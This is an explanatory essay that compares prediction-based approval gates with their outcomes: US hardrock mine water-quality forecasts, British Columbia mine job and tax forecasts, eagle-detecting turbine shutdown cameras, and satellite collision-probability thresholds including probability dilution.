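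The team identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 had needed an environmental review. No single archive held the reviews, so obtaining them took about 16 months of letters, emails and phone calls. The team collected 104 documents covering 71 mines, though some were shorter assessments instead of full statements. They chose 25 of these mines for detailed study, requiring available water measurements and seeking a variety of locations, metals, mining methods, climates and rock chemistry. They found no earlier document that compared the predictions in such reviews with the water quality that followed.

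Each statement could contain two forecasts, one of the pollution that might occur without preventive measures and one that took account of mitigation, such as a liner under a waste pile or a plant that treats the water. Regulators based their approval on the second forecast, which in nearly all the statements predicted that the water would meet the standards.

At 19 of the 25 mines (76%), mining caused pollution above a water quality standard. Two more mines had water above a standard, but conditions that existed before mining may explain it.

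| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining pushed pollution above a standard | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Those that had predicted low impacts without mitigation | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Those that had predicted low impacts with mitigation | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

The groundwater forecasts failed mainly because they overestimated how well mitigation would work. At 11 of the 13 mines that polluted groundwater, the consultants had recognised a moderate or high potential for harm without mitigation, but most of them predicted that mitigation would prevent it. With mitigation included, only the statement for the McLaughlin mine in California correctly predicted the problem, so the forecasts that regulators relied on had a recall of one in 13.

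Kuipers and colleagues concluded that the forecasts without mitigation were more accurate, and proposed using them to decide which mines need a full impact statement. Those forecasts were clearly more accurate for the 13 mines that polluted, but a consultant who predicted pollution at every mine would also have been right about all 13. A fair comparison therefore has to include false warnings at mines that stayed clean. The result supports closer scrutiny of mines with a high potential for harm more strongly than it supports refusing them permits.

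Predictions of acid drainage were poor even before anyone considered mitigation. The impact statements for 18 of the 25 mines predicted a low potential for it. Nine mines developed acid drainage, and the statements for eight of those had either predicted a low potential or provided no information. McLaughlin's statement was right about the water standards but wrongly predicted little acid.

Of the 19 mines, 12 had excessive or rising levels of toxic metals such as lead, mercury or cadmium, 11 of arsenic, and 10 of cyanide, which many gold mines use to extract gold from ore.

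### Leaking liners and unrepresentative rock

The team sorted the causes into three groups. Mitigation failed at 16 mines, and consultants misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11 and the movement or amount of water at six. These add up to more than 25 because some mines fell into more than one group.

Nine of the 16 mines with failed mitigation had a leaking liner, a failed embankment or a spill of tailings, the finely ground waste left after processing. At four mines, the plan to mix acid-forming rock with neutralising rock or keep it away from water did not work. At three others, the company had planned no suitable measure, had planned an inadequate one, or had not installed the one it planned. Beal Mountain in Montana disposed of waste water by spreading it on land, which affected nearby water. Jerritt Canyon in Nevada is counted in both of the first two groups.

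Many of the errors about rock came from sampling. Some consultants blended rock from different parts of a deposit into one sample, which can hide a pocket of acid-forming rock. Some assumed that the company would dig only in oxidised rock, which has already weathered. Others relied on the absence of acid in old tunnels nearby. At some mines, digging began before the long-term leaching tests were complete. Even a perfect chemical model would have failed in all these cases, because its data would not have represented the rock that was mined.

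The errors about water were more varied. At two mines, consultants overestimated how far clean water would dilute the pollution. At the Zortman and Landusky mine in Montana, they underestimated the size of storms.

A much simpler forecast might have been more accurate. Thirteen of the mines were close to surface water and had at least a moderate potential for acid drainage or leaching. Eleven of these 13 exceeded a surface-water standard, compared with four of the other 12. A rule that predicted exceedances at only those 13 mines would have been right about 19 of the 25. The statements' forecasts that accounted for mitigation were right about at most 11: McLaughlin and the ten mines that met the standards.

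That comparison somewhat favors the rule. To classify the rock, the team used the highest potential recorded in any of a mine's statements, including later ones that consultants wrote after pollution had appeared. The rule therefore relied on some information that the official who approved the mine did not have. It also comes from the same 25 mines used to test it here, so it may do worse on others.

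### How far the mine results can be trusted

Earthworks, an American group that campaigns to protect communities and the environment from the destructive effects of mining, published the comparison with support from the Wilburforce Foundation. Federal regulators and industry consultants reviewed versions of the work, but the team found it difficult to get every example reviewed and took sole responsibility for the contents.

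Earthworks' summary slightly reflects its interest. It states that 100 percent of the mines were predicted to comply with the standards, while the full comparison says "nearly all" and notes that McLaughlin was predicted to exceed them. In the mining trade press, Kosich's *Report blames faulty modeling, regulatory failures for U.S. mining water pollution* (2006) presented the findings as research prepared for an environmental organisation. Kuipers and Maest also took the results to scientific conferences. One of their papers, *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, used 24 case studies from the same research, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

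The choice of mines is a bigger concern than the publisher. Mines were selected partly for their access to water data, and mines with known pollution tend to have more of it. The team included mines without notable problems to balance this, but the 76% still isn't a reliable estimate for all US mines. At least 19 of the 71 mines with documents, or 27%, exceeded a standard, even if the 46 that weren't selected all stayed clean. Nearly all the statements had predicted that their mines would not exceed one.

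The 76% also doesn't reflect severity, since a mine that slightly exceeds the sulphate limit counts as much as one that badly contaminates a stream with arsenic. The clean mines are known to have been clean only up to 2006. Three of them are in the Californian desert, where there is little water to pollute, so they are weak evidence that the same predictions would hold in a wetter place.

### Mitigation on paper

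Whether a project is approved can depend on how well its mitigation is assumed to work. In a hypothetical case, untreated seepage from a mine would raise arsenic in a stream to 40 units, and the limit is 10. If a barrier stops 90% of the seepage, the level is 4 and the mine is within the limit. If it stops only 70%, the level is 12 and the mine should not have been permitted. Even if the consultant calculated the untreated seepage perfectly, the decision depended on a guess about how well an unbuilt barrier would work.

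Consultants in other countries are just as confident about mitigation. For *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (2020), Singh, Lerner and colleagues read 68 statements from seven jurisdictions: British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. In about a fifth of the statements, consultants rated the significance of each impact both before and after mitigation. Of the 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed mitigation, they judged that 425 (95%) would no longer be significant afterwards.

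Some of those judgements may have been right. Singh and colleagues did not visit the finished projects, so they could not tell how many of the 425 impacts the mitigation reduced. But they found no statement that documented both how effective its mitigation would be and how uncertain that was. In a typical jurisdiction, between 5% and 11% of the measures came with wording such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the developer would do anything. Such a promise is as hard to audit afterwards as a vague forecast, because a developer who does nothing can say that the measure was not feasible.

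A forecast can also be accurate for the period it covers but miss harm that comes later. Nine of the statements concerned mines at risk of acid drainage, which can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Most of them covered no more than four years after closure, and only one covered a period consistent with the scientific evidence.

The 68 statements contained few significant impacts, with a median of two per project. This may be because developers drop or redesign the worst projects before they write a statement, because the methods are biased against finding serious harm, or both. Reading the statements alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. When the team collected its data, officials had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4%, and were still considering the rest.

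### Promised jobs in British Columbia

Researchers have also audited forecasts of economic benefits. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with results for three coal mines in British Columbia, all in critical habitat for endangered caribou. The mines delivered 59% of the predicted employment and 34% of the predicted corporate tax. Officials had approved the mines partly because they expected these benefits to outweigh the harm to wildlife.

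The Mining Association of British Columbia called the study's information "outdated", according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. The study covered 1999 to 2019, and coal prices jumped in 2021. Conuma Resources, which has run the three mines since 2016, did not dispute the numbers but said the later gains should have closed much of the gap. It employed 1,073 people by 2023.

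That reply is partly persuasive. The original forecasts for the three mines total 565 jobs a year, judging by the figures in *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), an audit of a larger group of mines in the province. Conuma's workforce in 2023 was nearly twice that. But Willow Creek was supposed to close in 2013 and Wolverine in 2016, so the extra jobs came after the period their statements covered. People who needed work in 2010 did not get it then, and the land stayed disturbed for longer than planned.

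The larger audit covered 27 mines that the province had approved and that should have opened between 1995 and 2022. Thirteen had never operated. As in the British audit, the result depends heavily on which projects are counted. Seventeen mines, including the 13 that never opened, had enough employment data for a comparison, and on average they provided 12% of the jobs forecast. The other four, which did open, provided an average of 53%, ranging from almost nothing at a gravel mine that worked for a single year to 111% at the Mt. Milligan copper and gold mine.

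A minister deciding whether to accept the loss of caribou habitat needs to allow for the chance that the mine never opens, so the 12% average is more relevant. The 53% average is more useful for improving the method for estimating a working mine's staff, though four mines are too few to support much of a correction.

Production data were better, covering 11 of the mines that had opened. Output at these mines averaged 49% below forecast. One entry in the published table appears to be wrong. It lists the Brule coal mine as 67% below forecast, but the mine produced 1.33 million tonnes a year against a predicted 2 million, which is 33% below. Correcting this changes the average to 46% below forecast. The tax comparison provides little evidence about working mines because only one of its 14 mines had opened.

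Metal and coal prices were the most common reason for delays. Eleven of the 27 mines had also closed temporarily, for an average of nine years. Consultants predict the effects of the project as planned. A mine that opens late, stops when prices fall and restarts a decade later is in effect a different project, so its environmental and economic forecasts both become unreliable. During a temporary closure the workers leave, but the company can put off restoring the land. The Kemess South mine reached its production target and stopped in 2011, and nobody had cleaned up the site by 2024.

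The mining association has since commissioned its own study, described in Mining Weekly's *Mining Association of British Columbia confirms immense value of mining* (2026). The study uses 2024 data to estimate the economic impact of the province's 18 operating mines. It can show how much mining contributes today, but it leaves out the approved mines that never opened, which account for most of the missing jobs.

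### Following up after approval

An auditor who finds polluted water below a mine also needs to know whether the company built what it promised. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, therefore checked compliance with permit conditions separately from the accuracy of the predictions. If a mining company never installed a promised liner, the auditor can't tell from the pollution whether the liner would have worked, and the remedy is enforcement. If the company installed the liner correctly and it leaked, forecasters should expect less from liners in future.

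Monitoring can also make up for a poor forecast. At six other projects in Western Australia, managers responded to many impacts regardless of whether the statement had predicted them accurately, or at all. This is an argument for impact statements, because the process draws attention to the right subjects even when the numbers are wrong. Monitoring works best for harm that people can notice early and reverse. Once acid has begun to form inside a waste pile, a company may have to treat the water indefinitely.

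British Columbia's provincial assessment office told CTV News that rules in force since December 2019 require developers to disclose possible overestimates or shortfalls during the assessment. This could make developers more open about the uncertainty in new forecasts, but a disclosure made before approval is still a prediction. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey wrote in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (October 2025) that no government agency systematically checked how much of the promised benefit arrived. Collard and Dempsey also led the coal mine audit.

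Kuipers and Maest wanted mines' water measurements put online, with maps of the sampling points and records from before mining began. Without those earlier records, nobody can check a company's claim that pollution comes from natural conditions. Predictions would also have to state their uncertainty, which EIANZ observes that consultants tend to leave out, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. A consultant who wrote that sulphate at a named well would stay below 200 milligrams per litre for 30 years, with a 90% chance of being right, would be much easier to prove wrong.

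Checking the forecast for a large mine takes decades, and by then the consultants have usually moved on. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) suggested monitoring small developments, such as marinas and maintenance dredging, to make predictions more accurate. A biologist can compare the animals at existing marinas with those at nearby natural sites and use the difference to predict the effects of a new marina.

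## Wind turbines that stop for birds

Officials usually see a forecast of bird deaths before they approve a wind farm. After construction, some sites have a second check, using cameras to spot eagles and software to stop a turbine when an eagle comes too close. The developer's forecast covers the whole wind farm for years ahead, while the software predicts a single bird's path over the next few seconds.

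### Forecasting collisions

Scotland's nature agency describes a standard method in NatureScot's *Guidance on using an updated collision risk model* (2024). Observers record how long birds spend flying over the site and at what height. A spreadsheet converts these records into the number of times a year that birds would pass through the rotors if they ignored the turbines. From the size and speed of the bird and the blades, it then calculates the chance that a blade hits a bird on one passage. Since most birds steer clear, the last step keeps only the share that fail to do so. With invented numbers:

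1,000 passages × 10% chance of being struck × 2% that fail to avoid = 2 deaths a year

The 2% corresponds to an avoidance rate of 98%. If the consultant enters 99% instead, the share of birds that fail to avoid the rotor drops to 1% and the forecast halves to one death a year. If officials would accept at most 1.5 deaths a year, the wind farm would get its permit at 99% but not at 98%.

NatureScot's *Wind farm impacts on birds* (2025) recommends avoidance rates of 99% for golden eagles, 95% for white-tailed eagles and 98% for species without a rate of their own. The agency advises estimating these rates by comparing deaths at existing wind farms with the number the model predicts without avoidance. The avoidance rate is therefore a calibration factor, and it absorbs errors unrelated to birds' behaviour. If the model predicts 100 deaths without avoidance and searchers find one carcass, the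 estimated rate is 99%. If they missed a second carcass, the true rate was 98%, and every later forecast that uses 99% will be half what it should be.

*Collision Avoidance of Golden Eagles at Wind Farms* (Whitfield, 2009), the report behind the 99% avoidance rate for golden eagles, called collision risk models potentially useful but crude. Their estimates can be very uncertain. Gedir and colleagues (2025) used such a model to estimate that golden eagle deaths at US wind farms rose from 110 in 2013 to 270 in 2024, but the 80% interval for 2024 runs from 72 to 877.

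### Predicted risk and recorded deaths in Spain

In *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues (2012) compared risk assessments for wind farms near Tarifa, on the Spanish side of the Strait of Gibraltar, with the bird deaths that followed. They had found no earlier study that did this. In 1999 and 2000, observers had watched 53 proposed sites for more than 7,200 hours and counted 291,278 birds. Planners used the counts, the distance to nests and the presence of vulnerable species to sort the sites into three levels of risk. They approved 20 of the safer sites and rejected the other 33. From 2005 to 2008, after the wind farms opened, searchers checked the ground around all 252 turbines every day and found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures.

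The number of birds counted per hour explained only 0.04% of the variation in deaths between the wind farms. Sites at the lowest risk level did not have significantly fewer deaths than those at the next level up. Counts of vultures and kestrels each explained 14% of the variation in that species' deaths, though neither result was statistically significant.

The Spanish assessments ranked sites but did not predict how many birds would die, so this tested an assumption that collision risk models share rather than a full model. The assumption is that twice as many birds in the air will mean twice as many deaths.

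With only twenty wind farms in the sample, the true correlation for vultures could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.7, so the counts could still be a fair guide for that species. There are also no outcomes for the rejected sites, because nobody built on them. Ferrer and colleagues replied that approved and rejected sites overlapped widely in their numbers of vultures and kestrels. That reply is strong for those two species but weaker for birds as a whole, because the approved sites differed from one another much less than the rejected ones did, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

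Planners had chosen these sites as the safest, yet each turbine killed an average of 1.33 birds per year, one of the highest rates on record. The rejected sites might have been worse, but the assessments clearly did not prevent the approval of wind farms that kill many birds.

The most convincing suggested reason is scale. Soaring birds follow wind currents shaped by hills and ridges, so one turbine can be deadly while its neighbour is nearly harmless. Vulture deaths varied almost three times as much between turbines on the same wind farm as between wind farms. The observers could not watch the airspace around each future turbine because the assessments did not say where the turbines would stand. Their observations also overrepresented east and west winds. Surprisingly, counts of vultures and kestrels at rotor height were worse predictors than counts at all heights, even though a collision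 risk model depends on the number of birds flying at rotor height.

An operator can also wait to stop a turbine until a bird approaches. At 13 wind farms in southern Spain, stopping turbines when human observers saw vultures approaching halved vulture deaths, according to *Eagles enter rotor-swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021).

### How the cameras decide

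Top of the World is a wind farm in Wyoming with 110 turbines and many golden eagles. Its operator, Duke Energy, began using human observers to stop turbines in 2014 and switched to a camera system called IdentiFlight in 2018 and 2019. Each of the 47 camera units has eight fixed wide-angle cameras that detect moving objects. A ninth, movable camera measures the distance to an object and photographs it ten times a second. An algorithm classifies objects within 1,000 metres as eagles or something else. The system can stop a turbine only if the algorithm is at least 90% confident that an object is an eagle.

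The gate uses two imaginary cylinders around each turbine. From late August 2018, the inner one had a radius of 150 metres and the outer one 350 metres. The turbine keeps turning while an eagle is outside the outer cylinder, and always stops if the eagle enters the inner one. If the eagle is between the two, the software projects its path and orders a stop if it expects the bird to reach the rotor within 10 seconds. In September 2019 the operator raised this limit to 15 seconds.

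With the 10-second horizon, the prediction adds little to the distance rule. Suppose an eagle flies at 12 metres a second straight towards a rotor with 50-metre blades. The prediction stops the turbine when the eagle is 170 metres from its centre, only 20 metres before the eagle would enter the inner cylinder and trigger the distance rule. A 15-second horizon would trigger the stop at 230 metres.

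### Eagle deaths before and after

McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, compared eagle deaths at Top of the World before and after the cameras were installed, and did the same for a control site 15 kilometres away that had no cameras. The Applied Ecologist's *Editor’s Choice 58:3* (2021) pointed out that without a control, a fall in deaths could simply mean there were fewer eagles.

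Deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at the control site. If deaths at Top of the World would have risen as much without the cameras, the actual number was 0.37/2.13, or about 17%, of the expected number, which is a reduction of about 83%. The published estimate was a reduction of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 89%.

Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, estimated the reduction at 50%, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase. They objected that the original study had compared a four-year average with a single year and ignored normal variation between years. It had also assumed that Top of the World would have changed exactly as the control site did, and the size of the control site's change depended on the date chosen to separate "before" from "after". The original study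 also left out 7 of 42 reported eagle deaths without a clear reason.

McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* that they had chosen the date in advance and had left out the seven carcasses because people found them by chance or outside the search areas. They also objected that Huso and Dalthorp had ignored the control site, and reported that the reanalysis supported the cameras once it included the control data and the original date.

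By then the team had published a second analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022). It left out the year of installation and compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site. The estimated reduction in eagle deaths was 85%, but the interval widened to 12% to 100%, and the team conceded that its original intervals had been "too precise".

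### Why so few carcasses leave room for dispute

The second analysis used these carcass counts:

| | Before (4 years) | After (about 16.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World | 18 | 2 |
| Control site | 7 | 4 |

The raw counts give a reduction of 1 − (2/18)/(4/7), or 81%. If one more eagle had died at Top of the World and one fewer at the control site, the reduction would have been 61%. With four deaths at Top of the World and two at the control site, it would have been 22%.

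Chance could also account for part of the fall. At the old rate, searchers would have expected to find about six carcasses at Top of the World in the later period. Even if the danger had not changed, they would have found two or fewer about 5% of the time. That probability is higher if the danger varies from year to year, for example with the supply of prey, which was Huso and Dalthorp's point about annual variation.

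Searchers also miss carcasses, and they missed more at the control site in the later period because they searched it every 56 days instead of every 30, and not at all from August to October 2020. McClure and colleagues estimated that searches in the later period detected 74% of dead eagles, with an interval from 40% to 93%. The four carcasses could therefore represent between four and ten deaths. A higher number of deaths at the control site makes the cameras 15 kilometres away appear to have saved more eagles.

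The first study left out carcasses found by chance. That is defensible because detection rates from regular searches do not apply to them, but it can discard a lot of evidence. *Incidental eagle carcass detection can contribute to fatality estimation* (2023) notes that over half of the eagle deaths reported at wind farms from 1997 to 2012 were discovered outside standard searches.

The choice of control site affects the result even more. The second analysis found that the death rate at Top of the World fell 66%, from 4.48 eagles a year before the cameras to 1.54 after. At the control site, the rate rose from 1.84 to 3.92. If deaths at Top of the World had risen by the same proportion, about 9.5 a year would have been expected. Most of the 85% reduction therefore comes from this scaling rather than from the observed fall in deaths. The team also subtracted one site's change from the other's,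 which avoids the scaling. This gave 4.9 fewer deaths a year, with an interval from 11.3 fewer to 0.3 more.

The control site is the only check on changes that affected the whole area, so ignoring it, as the team accused Huso and Dalthorp of doing, would not solve the problem. The two sites' death rates had appeared to rise and fall together before the cameras arrived, which makes the control more credible.

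The human observers had been stopping turbines at Top of the World since 2014, so the "before" years already had some protection. The estimates therefore describe what the cameras added to the earlier arrangements, and the effect compared with no protection could be larger.

The cameras probably saved some eagles, but these data don't establish whether they prevented a tenth of the deaths or nearly all of them. Both teams called for more years of data from more sites.

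### Unnecessary stops and lost power

When a system blocks an action, it is usually impossible to observe what the action would have caused. When the software stops a turbine for an eagle, however, the eagle keeps flying, so the cameras can record whether it went where the software predicted. They cannot show whether a moving blade would have hit it.

From May 2018 to March 2019, the cameras recorded 23,625 cases in which a bird classified as an eagle met the criteria for stopping a turbine. The bird came within 150 metres in 10,222 of these cases and entered the space that the rotor sweeps in 3,015. In about seven of every eight cases, then, the bird never reached the rotor. Some cases date from the first months, when the criteria were wider and the cameras did not yet control the turbines, so the share of unnecessary stops may have been different under the later settings.

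Adjusting the rule for each turbine could avoid some of these stops. Of the birds that came within 150 metres, 19% entered the rotor area at the safest turbine and 45% at the most dangerous one, but the rule used the same cylinders at every turbine. This agrees with the Spanish finding that danger depends on the individual turbine. However, McClure and colleagues could identify only 11 of the 110 turbines as clearly safer or riskier than average, so the reduction in stops might be modest.

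Other stops happen because the system mistakes another large bird for an eagle. REWI, a US institute that studies renewable energy and wildlife, reported in its *Identiflight Result Summary* (2018) that in an early test IdentiFlight recognised eagles better than human observers did but was worse at recognising birds that were not eagles. The team in Wyoming had no figures for how often such mistakes stopped a turbine during its study.

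IdentiFlight, the manufacturer, states that most of its customers lose less than 1% of their annual power generation, but this figure does not separate necessary stops from unnecessary ones. Independent evidence is limited. *Bird collisions with wind generators in China* (2026), a review of ways to prevent collisions, found that performance assessments of automatic detection systems remain scarce and that companies keep some private. Researchers have developed standard test protocols, and the review suggests that agencies and operators consult them before choosing a system.

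## Satellite collision warnings, where more uncertainty can look like less risk

Turbine software projects an eagle's path 10 or 15 seconds ahead, but satellite operators often have to look a week ahead. In that time, small errors in a satellite's measured speed can put its predicted position off by hundreds of metres or even kilometres. When software finds that two objects will pass close together, it computes the probability that they will collide (Pc). A satellite that can steer usually moves out of the way if Pc exceeds a set threshold.

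The action that needs permission here is staying on course. A false permit leaves the satellite heading for a collision, and a false block makes it move unnecessarily. At NASA, analysts study each serious warning before anyone commands a move. SpaceX uses software on its Starlink internet satellites instead. It calls their avoidance moves "automated" in a securities filing, which Privett quotes in *Reply To*, a post on a British astronomy forum.

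### From two predicted positions to one probability

Radars and telescopes measure where an object is, and software fits an orbit to the measurements and projects it forward to the moment of closest approach. The software produces a best guess of the object's position and an uncertainty around it, which analysts usually treat as a three-dimensional bell curve. They combine the uncertainties of the two objects into one. Because the objects pass each other so fast, analysts can ignore the direction of travel and treat the encounter as a flat target seen head-on. The collision probability, Pc, is the share of the bell curve that falls inside a circle on that target. The circle's radius, R, is the sum of the two objects' radii.

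If the circle is small and the uncertainty is equal in both directions, the height of the bell curve hardly changes across the circle. Pc is then roughly that height, exp(−d²/2σ²)/(2πσ²), multiplied by the circle's area, πR²:

Pc ≈ (R²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty. For a combined radius of 20 metres and a predicted miss of 200 metres, three levels of uncertainty give these results:

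| σ | R²/2σ² | exp(−d²/2σ²) | Pc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 141 m | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| 2 km | 0.00005 | 0.995 | 0.00005 |

As σ grows, the second factor rises, because a gap of 200 metres becomes easier to explain as a tracking error. The first factor falls, because the same total probability spreads over a larger area, so less of it falls inside the circle. Pc peaks when σ is d/√2, or 141 metres here, and then declines. Engineers call this decline "probability dilution".

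Operators commonly move a satellite when Pc exceeds 0.0001. A gate with that limit would leave the satellite on course in both the first pass and the third, even though good tracking shows that the objects will almost certainly miss in the first, while the operator hardly knows where they are in the third. Even if the best estimate were a direct hit (d = 0), Pc at σ = 2 km would be only 0.00005. For objects of this size, no prediction can trigger the gate once σ exceeds about 1.4 km.

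Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this to looking for two cars in a large car park. If an attendant reports that they are at opposite ends, they are clearly not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but only because any two cars rarely are.

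### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (published in a Royal Society journal in 2019) that dilution is a symptom of a more general defect. Their theorem applies to any method that takes noisy data about a fixed quantity, such as the true gap between two satellites, and expresses the result as an ordinary probability distribution. With any such method, some false statement about the quantity will receive at least 99% confidence in at least 99% of repeated measurements, and the same holds for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

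The proof uses a region around the true value that is small enough to almost always contain less than 1% of the distribution. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1, so when the region contains less than 1%, the statement "the true value lies outside this region" receives more than 99% confidence, even though it is false.

For most quantities, such a false statement does no harm, as when someone is wrongly confident that a river's depth differs from its true value by at least a thousandth of a millimetre. For satellites, though, the tiny region can be the collision circle itself, and the false statement is then that they will miss each other. If σ is ten times the combined radius, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence in a miss, even when the objects are about to collide. Balch and his co-authors wrote that σ is usually more than ten times the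 combined radius.

The theorem does not show that the arithmetic behind Pc is wrong, that most assurances of safety are false, or that every probability distribution is dangerous. Analysts have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter. Balch and colleagues went further and concluded that it is generally unsafe to assign probabilities to fixed facts. That follows only for someone who judges a method by how it performs when a collision is coming. An operator may also care how often collisions occur, which the theorem leaves out.

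The proposed alternative is to draw a region around each predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a known frequency, and to move the satellite whenever two regions overlap. A region of four standard deviations contains the true position 99.9% of the time, so at most about 0.23% of real collision courses would go unnoticed. Poor tracking makes the regions larger and leads to more moves, so greater uncertainty no longer looks like lower risk. The guarantee assumes that tracking errors follow a bell curve and have no bias.

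*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) offered a different solution. It calculates confidence in the distance directly from how often measurements would come out as they did. In the paper's example, two objects collide if they come within 2 units, the measured gap is 5, and σ is 2.5. The usual calculation gives a collision probability of about 5%, while the paper's method gives 22%. The paper also simulated satellites that were barely on a collision course. Its method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of simulations, however noisy the data, whereas the usual calculation gave more confidence in a miss as the noise increased.

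### Counting the cost of moving

NASA's collision-avoidance programme accepts that a diluted Pc does not show that a satellite is safe, but still recommends using it. Hejduk and colleagues argued that moving a satellite has drawbacks, because a thruster can stick and scientific work has to stop until the satellite returns to its orbit. They therefore want evidence of danger before a satellite moves.

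If a collision would do 10,000 times as much harm as a move, moving reduces expected harm only when Pc is above 1 in 10,000. By that standard, the gate is right to treat the well-tracked pass and the badly tracked one alike, provided that Pc is well calibrated.

Suppose 20,000 passes each have a Pc of 0.00005. If Pc is well calibrated, about one will end in a collision. The gate permits all 20,000, so its recall is zero even though every probability was correct. Balch and colleagues object to missing that collision, while NASA objects to the 20,000 moves needed to prevent it. The choice depends on how much harm a collision would do, which the satellite's owner may underestimate by leaving out the danger that debris poses to other spacecraft in nearby orbits.

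NASA's team added that operators already accept far more danger from debris too small to track. At the time, the catalogue held about 22,000 of the roughly 500,000 objects large enough to destroy a satellite. This argument is weaker, since operators accept the danger from untracked debris because they can do nothing about it, but they can avoid an object in the catalogue.

Whether Pc is well calibrated is uncertain. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, point out that the standard formula assumes every possible miss is equally likely before any tracking. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it may not match how often different misses occur. They added up the Pc values for two satellites over 2021 to 2024 and compared the totals with a separate model of collision rates based on debris density. The totals roughly agreed for the weather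 satellite NOAA 20, but the total from Pc was much higher for ICESat-2, which measures ice. At least one of the two methods must be wrong for ICESat-2, and there are too few real collisions to tell which.

The same team estimated the gate's recall. For each pass, they calculated how often a direct hit would have produced a Pc above 0.0001 a day in advance, given the quality of the tracking. The average was 71% for the Earth-observing satellite Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for the Fermi gamma-ray telescope. With equal uncertainty in both directions, their formula reduces to:

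recall ≈ 1 − 2Tσ²/R²

T is the threshold, and recall is zero whenever the formula gives a negative number. Two of the three, Hejduk and Newman, had also written the 2019 defence of Pc, so the low figures do not come from opponents of the method. The same rule protected the three satellites to very different degrees.

### Lower thresholds, maximum Pc and fresh tracking

The table compares four possible gates using the 20-metre example. For each gate, it gives the largest predicted miss distance at which the satellite would still move.

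| Gate | Moves within (σ = 50 m) | Moves within (σ = 2 km) | Direct hits caught (σ = 2 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pc above 0.0001 | 180 m | Never moves | 0% |
| Pc above 0.0000003 | 250 m | 6.4 km | 99% |
| Maximum Pc above 0.0001 | 180 m | 1.2 km | 17% |
| 95% uncertainty region reaches the collision circle | 140 m | 4.9 km | 95% |

At σ = 50 metres, all four catch at least 98% of direct hits. Lowering the threshold has little downside there, but at σ = 2 km it requires the satellite to move for predicted misses of more than 6 km. Even the lower threshold fails once σ exceeds about 26 km.

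Salvatore Alfano proposed the maximum-Pc method, which calculates how high Pc could rise with better tracking. The analyst reduces the assumed uncertainty, keeps the predicted miss the same, and uses the highest resulting Pc. For a predicted miss of 200 metres, this raises the badly tracked pass from 0.00005 to 0.004 and leaves the well-tracked one at 0.00003, so the gate can now distinguish them. But the gate still fails to catch most direct hits at σ = 2 km, because with such poor tracking the predicted miss is usually more than 1.2 km even when the true miss is zero. Hejduk and colleagues noted from experience that real tracking data typically change the predicted miss as well as the uncertainty. *Covariance Manipulation for Conjunction Assessment* (Hejduk, 2016) reports that Alfano himself does not recommend maximum Pc as a direct measure of risk, though it may be useful for initial screening.

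NASA's team tried both alternatives on about 11,000 past warnings for 12 of its satellites. Among passes in the dilution region, these are the numbers that would have called for a move:

| Time before closest approach | Ordinary Pc | Maximum Pc | 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Maximum Pc roughly doubles the number of moves, and the region method multiplies it by six to ten. The team thought operators could not sustain the second increase. Hejduk and Snow (2024) complained in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that many proposals to replace Pc cover the theory but not such practical questions.

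Morris and colleagues examined a test that presumes a collision and lets the satellite stay on course only if the data make one implausible. Set to catch 99.99% of direct hits, the test would require about eight times as many moves as the present rule. A compromise version that caught only 90% would still have higher recall than the 0.0001 limit had for any of their three satellites, and its recall would not depend on tracking quality. They thought the extra moves could be worth it for large fleets that steer themselves.

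Often the best response is to track the object again. If new data reduced σ from 2 km to 141 metres and then to 50 metres, with the predicted miss still at 200 metres, Pc would rise from 0.00005 to 0.004 and then fall to 0.00003. An operator who had to decide at the peak would move the satellite, even though later data would show there was no need. NASA typically has to commit to a move about two days ahead, so it cannot always wait for Pc to fall.

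### Testing the uncertainty against later tracking

All of these gates depend on σ, which is an estimate. If a satellite's owner reports a σ of 50 metres when the true figure is 141, the calculated Pc for the 200-metre pass is more than 100 times too low. Overstating σ can also lower Pc, through dilution. An error in either direction can therefore cause a false permit.

Collisions are too rare to test Pc well, but analysts can test σ every day. They save a predicted position with its stated uncertainty, wait for new tracking, and measure how far off the prediction was. They divide the error by the stated uncertainty in that direction to get the Mahalanobis distance. An error of 300 metres where σ was 100 metres gives a distance of 3. If the stated uncertainties are realistic, the squared distance across all three position coordinates should average 3. A higher average means the owner is overconfident.

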